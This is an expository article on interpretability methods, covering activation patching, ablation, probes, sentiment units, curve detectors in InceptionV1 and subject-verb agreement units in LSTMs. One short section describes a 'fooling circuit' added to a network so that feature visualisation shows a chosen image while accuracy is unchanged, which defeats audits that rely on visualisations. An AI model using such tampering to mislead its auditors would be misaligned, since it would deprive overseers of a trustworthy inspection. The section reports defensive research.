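# From Observed Features to Verified Mechanisms in Neural Network Interpretability

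## Three kinds of evidence about what a network does inside

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how a neural network gets from its input to its output. A neural network turns an image or a piece of text into numbers, then does arithmetic on them in a series of layers to produce a result, such as a label for the image or a score for every possible next word. Training adjusts millions or billions of internal weights until the results are good. Nobody writes the rules the layers follow, so the finished network comes with no description of its procedure.

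A network's activations are the numbers it computes at a given layer and position while processing an input. Anyone with a copy of the network can record all of them, or overwrite some and let the remaining layers run. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that researchers therefore avoid the usual problem in causal inference, which is that important variables go unobserved. The difficulty is finding a few simple regularities among an enormous number of details.

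Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to these numbers. Attention heads move information between token positions. Feed-forward layers, or MLPs, transform the information at each position, and their individual units are called neurons. At the end, the network gives every candidate next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

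A feature is a unit, or a direction in the space of activations (a weighted combination of many units), that tracks some property of the input or output, such as a curved edge, a plural noun or an angry tone. Calling something a feature does not imply that it has a causal role. Researchers may have observed only that the feature is present. They may also have intervened and found that changing the feature changes the network's behaviour. Or they may have a component-level account, which identifies the parts of the network that compute the feature and the later parts that take it as input. Each stage needs evidence that the previous one does not supply.

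### Observing a feature

Observational evidence comes from recording activations without changing them. The simplest method is to collect the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and look for what they have in common. A more formal method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. If a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether the subject of a new sentence is singular or plural, the layer contains information about grammatical number. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of features from the activations themselves, also begin from observation.

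None of this shows that the network uses the information. Geiger and colleagues prove this with a small network in which a probe succeeds on a representation that has no influence on the output. A second worry is that a probe is itself a trained model, so it is hard to separate what the probe has learned from what the network had already learned. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) raise this worry in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, drawing on earlier work on probes.

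### Intervening on it

In an intervention, a researcher changes an internal activation, runs the rest of the network, and measures the output. Ablation, the bluntest kind, removes a component's contribution, commonly by setting its activation to zero, setting it to its average over a dataset, or replacing it with its value on another input (resample ablation). The choice matters because an ablation that pushes a network into a state it never otherwise enters can break behaviour for reasons that have little to do with the component's usual job. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that zero has no special meaning for most activations, which makes the average a slightly more principled substitute. Resample ablation also keeps the later layers closer to their normal operating conditions, because the replacement values come from a real input.

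Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean value.

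If the model answers "Paris" in the last run and not in the one before, the component carries something that matters for the answer. Patching can only find what differs between the two prompts, so the information it identifies depends on how they differ. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre locates the parts that process the landmark. Patching from an Italian translation locates the parts that process the language, and may miss the factual recall completely because both prompts involve the same recall.

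Steering adds to a feature's activation, or fixes it at a chosen value, to change the output in a desired way. It is the most vivid intervention and perhaps the easiest to over-interpret, since a direction that controls behaviour need not be the one the network relies on without intervention. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability should borrow its standards from causal inference. They describe what steering establishes as a control handle. The handle may mix several concepts, and other handles may work as well.

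Two papers did much to bring interventions of this kind into the study of language models. Vig and colleagues adapted causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. In their example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the illness. In a network, the intermediate variable is a neuron or an attention head. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 (a language model OpenAI released in 2019) assigned a probability of about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect through one component, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that component to its value for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man"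 and held the component at its value for "nurse". On a set of sentences about pronouns and occupations, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in the small version of GPT-2 matched the effect of changing all of them.

Geiger and colleagues started with a hypothesis about the algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it first computes x + y at some location and then adds z. The researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6), saves the activation at that location, and inserts it into a run on (1, 2, 3), which would normally return 6. If the location holds the sum of the first two numbers, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This is called an interchange intervention, which they credit to a 2020 paper by Geiger and other co-authors. It is mechanically the same operation as activation patching, but it adds a precise prediction. A weaker test would only require the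 output to change, while this one requires it to change to the correct number for every pair of inputs. When Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a BERT model that had learned to judge logical relations between sentences, they found that it partly followed the hypothesised structure, while a weaker network of an older design did not.

### How much did the patch restore?

A patched run usually lands somewhere between the clean run and the corrupted one, so researchers need a scale. Zhang and Nanda use the logit difference, the score of the correct answer minus the score of the incorrect one, and normalise it:

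patching score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is 3.0 in the clean run and −1.0 in the corrupted run, and that restoring one component brings it to 2.0. The score is (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75, so the patch closed three quarters of the gap. A score of 1 means full restoration, and 0 means the patch had no effect.

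*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that the score can fall outside that range. A negative value means that the patch moved the output further from the clean answer, and a value above 1 means that the patch overshot it. A high score does not always mean that the right answer's logit has risen. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a corrupted model tends to favour the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that merely damages the model and flattens its preferences will also raise the logit difference. They advise looking at the two logits separately. Zhang and Nanda also found that the method used to corrupt the prompt can change which components look important, even for the same model and task.

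Scores for different components need not add up to 1, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that three quarters of the mechanism is in that component.

### Sufficient but not necessary

Patching clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run (noising, also called resample ablation) tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates, and a small numerical version makes it clear.

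Two toy networks each have two components, A and B, whose values are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In the first network, either component is enough to produce the right answer, and the logit difference is 4 × max(A, B) − 1. In the second, both are needed, and the logit difference is 4 × min(A, B) − 1.

| Run | A | B | Either is enough | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
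| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Corrupted, with A restored | 1 | 0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Clean, with A knocked out | 0 | 1 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Clean, with A and B knocked out | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

In the either-is-enough network, restoring A gives a patching score of 1, so A is sufficient. By symmetry, B also scores 1, and the two scores total 2. Knocking out either one alone changes nothing, because the other still delivers the answer. A researcher who ran only these single ablations would wrongly conclude that neither component plays a part. Ablation reveals their role only when both are knocked out together. In the both-needed network, restoring A alone has no effect, but knocking it out destroys the behaviour.

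Real transformers contain something close to an arrangement in which either of two components is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which normally contribute little to a task but take over when a researcher ablates the main head for that task. The takeover is usually partial. In one study they cite, the backup made up about 70% of what the ablation had removed, so the ablation showed only about a third of the original component's true effect. A null or small result from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part in the task.

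### From an effect to a circuit

A circuit is a set of components and connections that is hypothesised to carry out a particular behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda give an imaginary example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit for "Prize". This description specifies what each part does and in what order, which no single patching score could do.

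It also shows why researchers cannot determine a circuit from a list of scores alone. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring only the neuron brings "Prize" back, because the neuron's clean value already includes the head's contribution. Restoring only the head does nothing, since "Peace" is still missing. Denoising therefore identifies only the neuron, while noising identifies both. To learn how the parts connect, researchers use path patching, in which the changed activation reaches only one chosen later component and all others still receive the original. Ordinary patching gives the same results whether a head acts through a second head or acts directly on the output while the second head only amplifies or dampens the result. Path patching can distinguish the two cases.

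Researchers decide by convention how much evidence a circuit needs, and the conventions have become stricter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, requires several kinds of evidence together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used to find the circuit. A common summary measure is faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when researchers leave only the proposed circuit intact. High faithfulness does not rule out a second circuit that would do as well.

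### Pearl's three levels

Interpretability researchers now often borrow the computer scientist Judea Pearl's division of causal questions into three levels. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) calls them, from lowest to highest, association, intervention and counterfactual. Information from a lower level cannot settle a question from a higher one. What a symptom tells me about a disease is a question of association, and a conditional probability P(y | x) answers it. Whether my headache will go if I take aspirin is a question of intervention, written P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means setting x rather than just observing it. Whether the aspirin stopped my headache is a counterfactual question, because the answer depends on what would have happened in that one past case if I hadn't taken it.

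Observing a feature gives evidence at the level of association, and ablating, patching or steering it gives evidence at the level of intervention. A circuit account does not reach the third level, the counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues place circuit discovery at the level of intervention, because it typically establishes that a particular ablation changes behaviour on average over the prompts that the researchers tried. They use refusal as their example. A probe that predicts whether a chatbot will refuse a request is association. Replacing an activation and finding that refusals become more frequent is intervention. A counterfactual would identify what internal change would have made the chatbot refuse a particular harmful request that it complied with. A circuit diagram based on averages does not show this, so it is a more detailed result at the same level as a single ablation.

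Pearl's obstacle to counterfactuals is that nobody can give a patient a drug, then go back and withhold it. Vig and colleagues observe that a network has no such problem, since a researcher can run the same sentence again under any intervention. The counterfactual for a single prompt can therefore be computed if the change is fully specified. Joshi and colleagues insist on this condition because the researcher must decide which other activations stay fixed, and in a network with backup heads the answer depends on that decision. The result also covers only that run and no other prompt. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat "this component was necessary" as a counterfactual claim, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda use "necessary" for what a noising experiment shows on a given set of prompts, which is a weaker claim and easier to test. Authors do not always make clear which sense they intend. In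 a pilot audit, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half of the claims they examined could be read as stronger than the evidence allows.

### An example: sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, with 4,096 units. It was trained only to predict the next byte of text, without sentiment labels. When they fitted simple classifiers to its activations, they noticed that the classifiers relied almost entirely on one unit. The distribution of that unit's values on film reviews from the website IMDB had two well-separated peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all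 4,096 units.

The evidence so far is observational, but in the same paper the researchers also intervened by fixing the unit at +1 or −1 while the model wrote reviews. At +1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced mostly complaints, though some of the negative samples also included cheerful sentences. Radford and colleagues suspected that this was due to the training data, which held over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. The generated samples support the claim that setting the unit influences the tone of the text, but the researchers reported no success rate and did not test whether the model could still convey sentiment with the unit removed. They also left open why the network had gathered sentiment into one unit, and did not trace how the rest of the network computes the unit's value.

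Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied the same property in two kinds of transformer, GPT-2 and a family of open models called Pythia. They looked for a direction instead of a single unit and found one with each of five methods, using template sentences about films. In GPT-2's first layer the five directions were much alike, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 (1 means identical), compared with 0.02 or less for a random direction. They then patched only the part of the activation that lies along the direction. In one Pythia model, swapping the sentiment value between paired phrases from real film reviews flipped the model's verdict in 53.5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. The 53.5% result came from the method that learns its direction by maximising the effect of the patch. With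 the direction found by plain clustering, the figure was 14.8%. The gap is a reason for some caution, and Tigges and colleagues warn that the stronger method may overfit.

Their component-level account covers GPT-2 small and prompts of the form "I thought this movie was [adjective], I [verb] it. Conclusion: This movie is". The circuit consists of nine attention heads. Some attend to the adjective and verb and store a summary of their sentiment at the second "movie". Others, at the end of the prompt, use the adjective, the verb and that summary to make a word like "great" or "terrible" more likely. To check this account, they patched the whole circuit at the adjective and verb. Patching along every direction flipped the prediction in 97% of cases, while patching along the sentiment direction alone flipped it in 58.3%. The sentiment direction therefore carries most, but by no means all, of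 what the circuit passes on.

The same paper found that a larger Pythia model stores a summary of the preceding clause at commas, even though commas have no sentiment of their own. No list of strongly activating words would have suggested this. On real reviews that the model had classified perfectly, removing the sentiment direction at every token cut accuracy from 100% to 62%, while removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half as much. However, Tigges and colleagues concentrated on attention heads and hardly examined the MLPs, and their circuits do not explain all of the behaviour. They also suspect that the single direction would split into several more specific ones on closer study.

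### Defining the lag

Each case has two lags, both measured from the first published observation of a feature: the time to the first published intervention on it, and the time to the first published account of the components that compute and use it. For sentiment, the observation and the intervention were both published in April 2017, so the first lag is zero. The account of the components followed in October 2023, six and a half years later.

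Such figures are approximate, so differences of a few months between cases mean very little. The sentiment case shows most of the reasons. Tigges and colleagues traced a feature similar to the unit that Radford and colleagues had found, but in networks of a different design, so six and a half years is the lag for the concept rather than for any one network. The starting date also depends on how narrowly one defines the feature. Radford and colleagues cite work from 2015 that had already found interpretable units in text models, for position within a line and for being inside a quotation, and a looser definition would count from then. The end date is uncertain because no agreed threshold separates a partial circuit from a full one. Someone who required the MLPs as well would consider the component-level account of sentiment still incomplete in 2023. Publication dates are imprecise too, since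 a preprint may precede the journal version by a year or more, and neither date shows when the experiment took place. Finally, a lag will look too short if an earlier observation has been overlooked, or too long if an earlier circuit has been.

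## Curve detectors in an image classifier

For several years, work on image classifiers was ahead of work on language models. Almost three years before Tigges and colleagues traced a sentiment circuit in GPT-2, a group based mainly at OpenAI had explained how an image classifier detects curves, down to individual weights. The classifier, InceptionV1, is a convolutional network that Google researchers introduced in 2014. It sorts photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into categories such as breeds of dog.

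Each unit in a convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image, producing a map of activations with one value per patch. For each patch, the unit computes a pre-activation, which is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer. It then applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

### How researchers found the units

The researchers collected the ImageNet images that activated each unit most. They also used feature visualisation, or activation maximisation, in which an optimiser starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation. The final image shows what activates the unit most strongly. For ten units in an early layer called mixed3b, both methods produced images of curves, with a different orientation for each unit.

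*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) traces hints of curve-detecting units to figures that Zeiler and Fergus published in 2013. Chris Olah, a co-author, noticed in mid-2018 that the curve units formed a family.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used curve detectors to argue for three claims, which it called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions in activation space, often to single neurons. The second is that weights connect features into circuits that researchers can read. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. To support universality, the paper reported curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but it described this evidence as anecdotal.

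Olah and colleagues define a circuit as any set of features together with the weights between them. This definition is looser than the one now common in language-model research, because a circuit need not account for anything the whole network does.

### Seven arguments that the units detect curves

*Zoom In* lists seven arguments for the curve detectors, and *Curve Detectors* supplies the experiments for those that do not depend on weights.

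| Argument | What the researchers do | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Optimise an image to activate the unit | Observational, with a manipulated input |
| Dataset examples | Examine ImageNet images that activate the unit to different degrees | Observational |
| Synthetic examples | Draw curves of known radius and orientation | Observational, with a manipulated input |
| Joint tuning | Rotate images and record which units fire | Observational, with a manipulated input |
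| Feature implementation | Read the weights leading into the unit | Inspection of weights |
| Feature use | Read the weights leading out of the unit | Inspection of weights |
| Handwritten circuit | Set the weights by hand and compare the responses | Reconstruction |

Changing the image is more informative than collecting examples because it can show that curves cause the unit to fire. Olah and colleagues say that feature visualisation establishes a causal link, and it does establish one from the image to the unit. Whether the unit affects the network's answer is a separate question, and none of the seven arguments tests it by removing the units and measuring classification accuracy.

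The most detailed experiments concern a single unit, 3b:379. Many of the images that activate it most strongly show clocks, so a researcher who looked only at those might take it for a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues therefore sampled images across the whole range of activations. Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing the unit's activations. The groups separated well by activation, with strong activations for curves at the expected orientation and strongly negative pre-activations for curves turned more than 45 degrees away.

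Weak activations were harder to interpret. The unit fires in only about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and it seemed to fire weakly or not at all on most of the images labelled as curves. The researchers attributed this partly to labelling errors. They also argued that strong activations should count for more, and weighted each activation by its size, so that one activation of 1,000 counts as much as 100 activations of 10. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output.

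That leaves much unexplained. The researchers suggest that the remainder is labelling errors and noisy images that make the unit misfire. Their visualisations showed faint curves in many of the images labelled as unrelated. They may well be right, but the visualisations come from the technique whose reliability is in question, so they are weaker evidence than the blind labels.

Drawn curves gave a cleaner test, and some raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. Changes in colour or brightness made little difference, but the response grew as the researchers gradually rounded an angle into a curve. The drawings also exposed a weakness, because barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations. In the rotation experiments, as one unit stopped firing, another started. There were gaps at some orientations,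 but units that respond to curves in two different orientations partly filled them.

### Reading the weights and rewriting them

The circuit arguments start from simpler curve detectors in the layer before mixed3b. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each of these to each full curve detector. When the two have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace out the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The full detector therefore becomes active when the earlier detector fires at successive points along an arc. Earlier detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights at those points, so they suppress the full detector. InceptionV1 computes each connection in two steps with a ReLU between them, but Olah and colleagues simplified the grids by multiplying the steps together as if the ReLU were absent.

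In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced the computation back through the earlier layers. Small edge detectors called Gabor filters combine into crude line detectors. These combine into cleaner line detectors and early curve detectors, which combine into the full curve detectors. The circuit has roughly 50,000 weights, but the weights for one orientation are approximately rotated copies of those for another, so an explanation of one detector applies to most of the family.

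To test the explanation, Olah built a replacement for the learned units by setting all the weights of a small network by hand, following the algorithm rather than copying the learned weights. On drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations, the artificial units responded much as the learned ones did. This is good evidence that the researchers had understood the algorithm, since a badly mistaken description would be unlikely to produce a working copy. But the artificial units handled colour and texture less well. Photographs vary in both, so the match on drawn curves does not establish how much of InceptionV1's accuracy the artificial units would restore if they replaced the learned ones.

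Nanda notes in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that the curve circuit is not end-to-end, because it stops at a neuron in the middle of the network. Researchers later found circuits in language models that run all the way to a predicted word. *Zoom In* traces part of the next step, to units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, but not as far as a category such as "clock".

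The case is therefore hard to date. *Zoom In*, from March 2020, was the first publication to describe the family as curve detectors, and it also sketched the circuit. The fuller component-level account followed ten months later, in January 2021. Of the seven arguments, the hand-built units published with that account come closest to an intervention, so on a generous reading January 2021 is the intervention date too. Both lags would be more than seven years if counted from the hints of 2013. Researchers worked out how the network computes this feature before publishing much about what depends on it, whereas in the sentiment case they changed the feature first and traced its circuit much later.

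### Are selective units important?

Two years before *Zoom In*, a group at DeepMind had given a reason to doubt that easily interpreted units matter much. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit favours one class of image over the others:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation across all other classes. A unit that averages 0.8 on cats and 0.2 on everything else scores 0.6. A score of 1 means the unit is active for only one class, and a score of 0 means its average activation is the same for every class.

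Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero and measured how much performance dropped. They used three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs) and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the drop in performance was only 0.095. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, mostly because of units in the early layers. In the ImageNet network, highly selective units were no more important than the rest.

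Zero was chosen because setting units to their average did more harm in the CIFAR-10 networks. This is an exception to Heimersheim and Nanda's later preference for averages. Zero is probably the more typical value for a unit that is usually off.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods built around selective units, including activation maximisation, may be misleading. Their results undermine the inference that a network depends on a unit because the unit has a clear meaning. DeepMind (2018) gave the example of a neuron that is active only for cats. But curves appear in many classes of object, including clocks, cups and wheels, so a curve detector could easily have a low class selectivity score and still be important. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not measure selectivity for features, and InceptionV1 was not among the networks they studied.

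The closest available evidence suggests that curve detectors matter for accuracy. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units that respond strongly to one orientation hurt accuracy more than removing units with little orientation preference. Curve detectors also respond strongly to one orientation, although Ukita's result is not specifically about curves.

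Removing one unit at a time is a weak test, because redundant units can each look dispensable. *Selectivity considered harmful* cites work that reproduced the single-unit result but found selectivity beneficial when many units were removed together. Ablation also cannot show whether a network needed to develop selective units, so Leavitt and Morcos penalized class selectivity during training. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they report that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and that learning it can sometimes impair them. This is stronger evidence than the ablations, but it too concerns selectivity for classes.

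Later work has complicated the question without settling it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity matters for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training data), which a test on the finished network would miss. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) looked at weights instead of responses. Removing the neurons with the top 10% of weights from two residual networks cut their CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 10%, the level of chance, and retraining did not restore it. Retraining did restore performance when the removed neurons came from any other weight range. So some units are much harder to replace than others, but this study gives no reason to think that they are the ones people can easily interpret.

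### Feature visualisations that mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues added a "fooling circuit" to a trained network. The circuit made feature visualisation produce whatever picture they chose, such as the Mona Lisa, while the network kept its accuracy on ImageNet. This is possible because the visualisation depends on how a unit responds to artificial images, whereas accuracy depends on photographs, and a network can process the two differently.

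An auditor therefore cannot rely on visualisations alone if another party could have altered the model. The result is less damaging to the work on InceptionV1, because building a fooling circuit requires access to the model and the demonstration does not show that ordinary training produces one. The blind labels, drawn curves and weights also support the same reading of the curve units without relying on optimised images. The evidence is much weaker for units labelled only from their visualisations, which in a large network could be most of the units anyone has looked at.

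### Months of work on ten neurons

*Curve Detectors* reports that understanding the family took months, although the researchers had expected it to take a week. According to the paper, the basics of a unit are often clear at a glance, so the time went into checking. Curves were also a favourable case, because they are easy to draw and their detectors lie only a few layers from the image and come in rotated copies. A dog's head has none of these advantages, and the paper suggests using a 3D model to generate test images of one.

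The more serious obstacle is that many neurons have no single meaning. *Zoom In* calls these neurons polysemantic. One unit in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features and cannot be interpreted as any one of them. Olah and colleagues found a fairly pure car detector in one layer feeding several units in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition, and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. Treating each neuron as a feature works for much of InceptionV1, but Nanda judges that it works only slightly, at best, for transformers, so the method could not simply be applied to language models.

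Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers of InceptionV1 and found curve features at orientations where the original ten neurons had gaps. Each learned dictionary contained two to eight times as many features as its layer had neurons. Some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable turned out to contribute to interpretable features. This fits the claim in *Zoom In* that features are directions, but it also means that months of close study had missed curve detectors in the layer being studied.

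Other researchers have automated the search for circuits, mostly in other networks. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes an algorithm that scores connections in AlexNet, an older image classifier, by their contribution to one category and removes the lowest-scoring ones. A median of 5% of the connections preserved 85% of the original score on the researchers' measure of function. Andrade (2025) tests circuits of this kind on images that were not used to find them. Unlike the curve circuit, these circuits reach the network's output, but pruning alone does not explain what the remaining connections compute.

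## Subject–verb agreement: from probes to tests of use

Research on curve detectors explained a feature without showing how much the classifier's answers depended on it. Research on grammatical agreement started instead with a behaviour that is easy to score. After "The keys to the cabinet", an English speaker expects "are", because the verb agrees with "keys". Linguists call "cabinet" an agreement attractor because it is nearer to the verb and has the opposite number from "keys". A network that copies the number of the latest noun will wrongly choose "is".

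Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) turned this into a test in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They took about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences, cut each one off before a present-tense verb, and used a tenth of them to train and tune a small LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The LSTM had to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural, and it was wrong on only 0.83% of the remaining sentences. But most sentences are easy, and even a version that saw only the common nouns had an error rate of just 4.2%. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the LSTM's error rate was about 6%, compared with 46.4% for the nouns-only version.

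An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did much worse, and on the hardest sentences it fell below chance. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to teach a network subject–verb agreement. But in 2018, according to the review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), Gulordava and colleagues trained LSTMs on next-word prediction alone and found high accuracy on long-distance agreement in four languages. The next two studies examined their English network.

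Linzen and colleagues also plotted the activations of their network's 50 units on phrases such as "the toys of the boy" and "the toys that the boy". One unit held the number of "toys" throughout the first phrase, but in the second it reset at "that" and switched to the number of "boy", the noun the next verb must agree with. The researchers observed this unit without intervening on it, and the network had been explicitly trained on grammatical number.

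### Changing what the probe reads

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained probes to predict the verb's number from the activations of Gulordava's network. In the memory cells of the second layer, the probes averaged 91% accuracy on sentences where the network chose the right verb, and 65% where it chose the wrong one. In a test on sentences with an attractor, the gap was already present at the subject, before the attractor appeared. Part of the error therefore seems to come from how the network first stores the subject's number.

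They then used the probes to change the activations. After the network had read the subject, they calculated which direction of change in its activations would bring the probe's prediction closer to the correct number. They moved the activations a small step in that direction and let the network read on. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. For example, after "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network had originally scored "suggest" slightly above "suggests" (−5.70 against −5.75, where higher means more likely). After the change, "suggests" scored −5.69 and "suggest" scored −6.44, while the scores of the other words hardly changed.

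Giulianelli and colleagues took this as evidence that the probes had found features the network uses. The result does show that later computation responds to the directions the probes found. However, the researchers used the correct answer to decide which way to push the activations, so this is steering, which shows only that the directions can be used to control the network's behavior.

### Two units that carry number

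In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) instead set each of the same network's 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and measured agreement accuracy on sentences built from templates. Removing either of two units affected accuracy much more than removing any of the others.

| Example | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
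|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | Drop under 10 points |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | Drop under 10 points | 54.2% |
| The boys greet | 100% | Drop under 10 points | Drop under 10 points |

Unit 776 matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. They were the only units whose removal consistently reduced accuracy on the harder sentences to around chance. On Linzen's Wikipedia sentences, removing unit 776 cut accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 had no comparable effect. The role of unit 988 became clear only because the templates separated singular from plural subjects.

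The network still handled short sentences after either ablation because other units also carry number over short distances. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten such units, which all track the most recent noun. Removing all ten together significantly hurt performance on the easy sentences, which no single ablation had done. The toy network had the same kind of redundancy, since either of its two components was enough.

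The connectivity analysis explained how a number unit keeps its value while other nouns go by. An LSTM updates each memory cell as follows:

C_t = f_t × C_(t−1) + i_t × C̃_t

Here C_(t−1) is the old content, C̃_t is the candidate value at the current word, and the forget gate f_t and input gate i_t are numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a cell holds −1 for a singular subject and the candidate value at a plural noun is +1. With f = 0.95 and i = 0.05, the new content is −0.95 + 0.05 = −0.90, so the cell still records a singular subject. With the two gate values swapped, the new content is −0.05 + 0.95 = 0.90, so the cell no longer records that the subject is singular.

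To find out what controls the gates, the researchers trained a regression to predict how many phrases were still open at each word, and examined the units it relied on most. The activity of one of these, unit 1150, rises between the subject and its verb and drops right after that verb, even when another verb comes in between. Its weights into the two number units are exceptionally positive for the forget gates (8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations from the average) and exceptionally negative for the input gates (−16.2 and −7.2). When unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes these gates to preserve the stored number and block input from new nouns. At the output, the number units' weights to singular verb forms have the opposite sign from their weights to plural forms.

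This account traces the process from sentence structure to the choice of verb, so it goes further than the account of the curve circuit, which stopped in the middle of its network. Some parts have stronger evidence than others. Ablation directly supports the role of the two number units. The evidence for the link from unit 1150 to these units comes from its weights and activity, and the researchers did not cut that connection to see whether the number units then lost track of the subject. Removing the whole group of syntax units reduced accuracy on most of the harder tasks, but removing unit 1150 alone did not have the consistent, drastic effect of removing a number unit, possibly because other units partly do the same job.

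### What a high probe score can mean

Geiger and colleagues' small network showed that a probe can decode information that a network never uses. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) found something similar in a network that had learned to fill in missing word endings in Basque. Even when the network predicted the wrong ending, probes could largely recover the grammatical information needed for the right one.

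A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this danger for part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always be tag 17 whatever the sentence. No grammatical knowledge helps with this, and a probe can succeed only by memorising the tag of each word. They then defined

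selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task,

which has nothing to do with the class selectivity that Morcos and colleagues measured in image classifiers. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the second can memorise almost anything, so its accuracy says much less about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 at almost no cost in accuracy.

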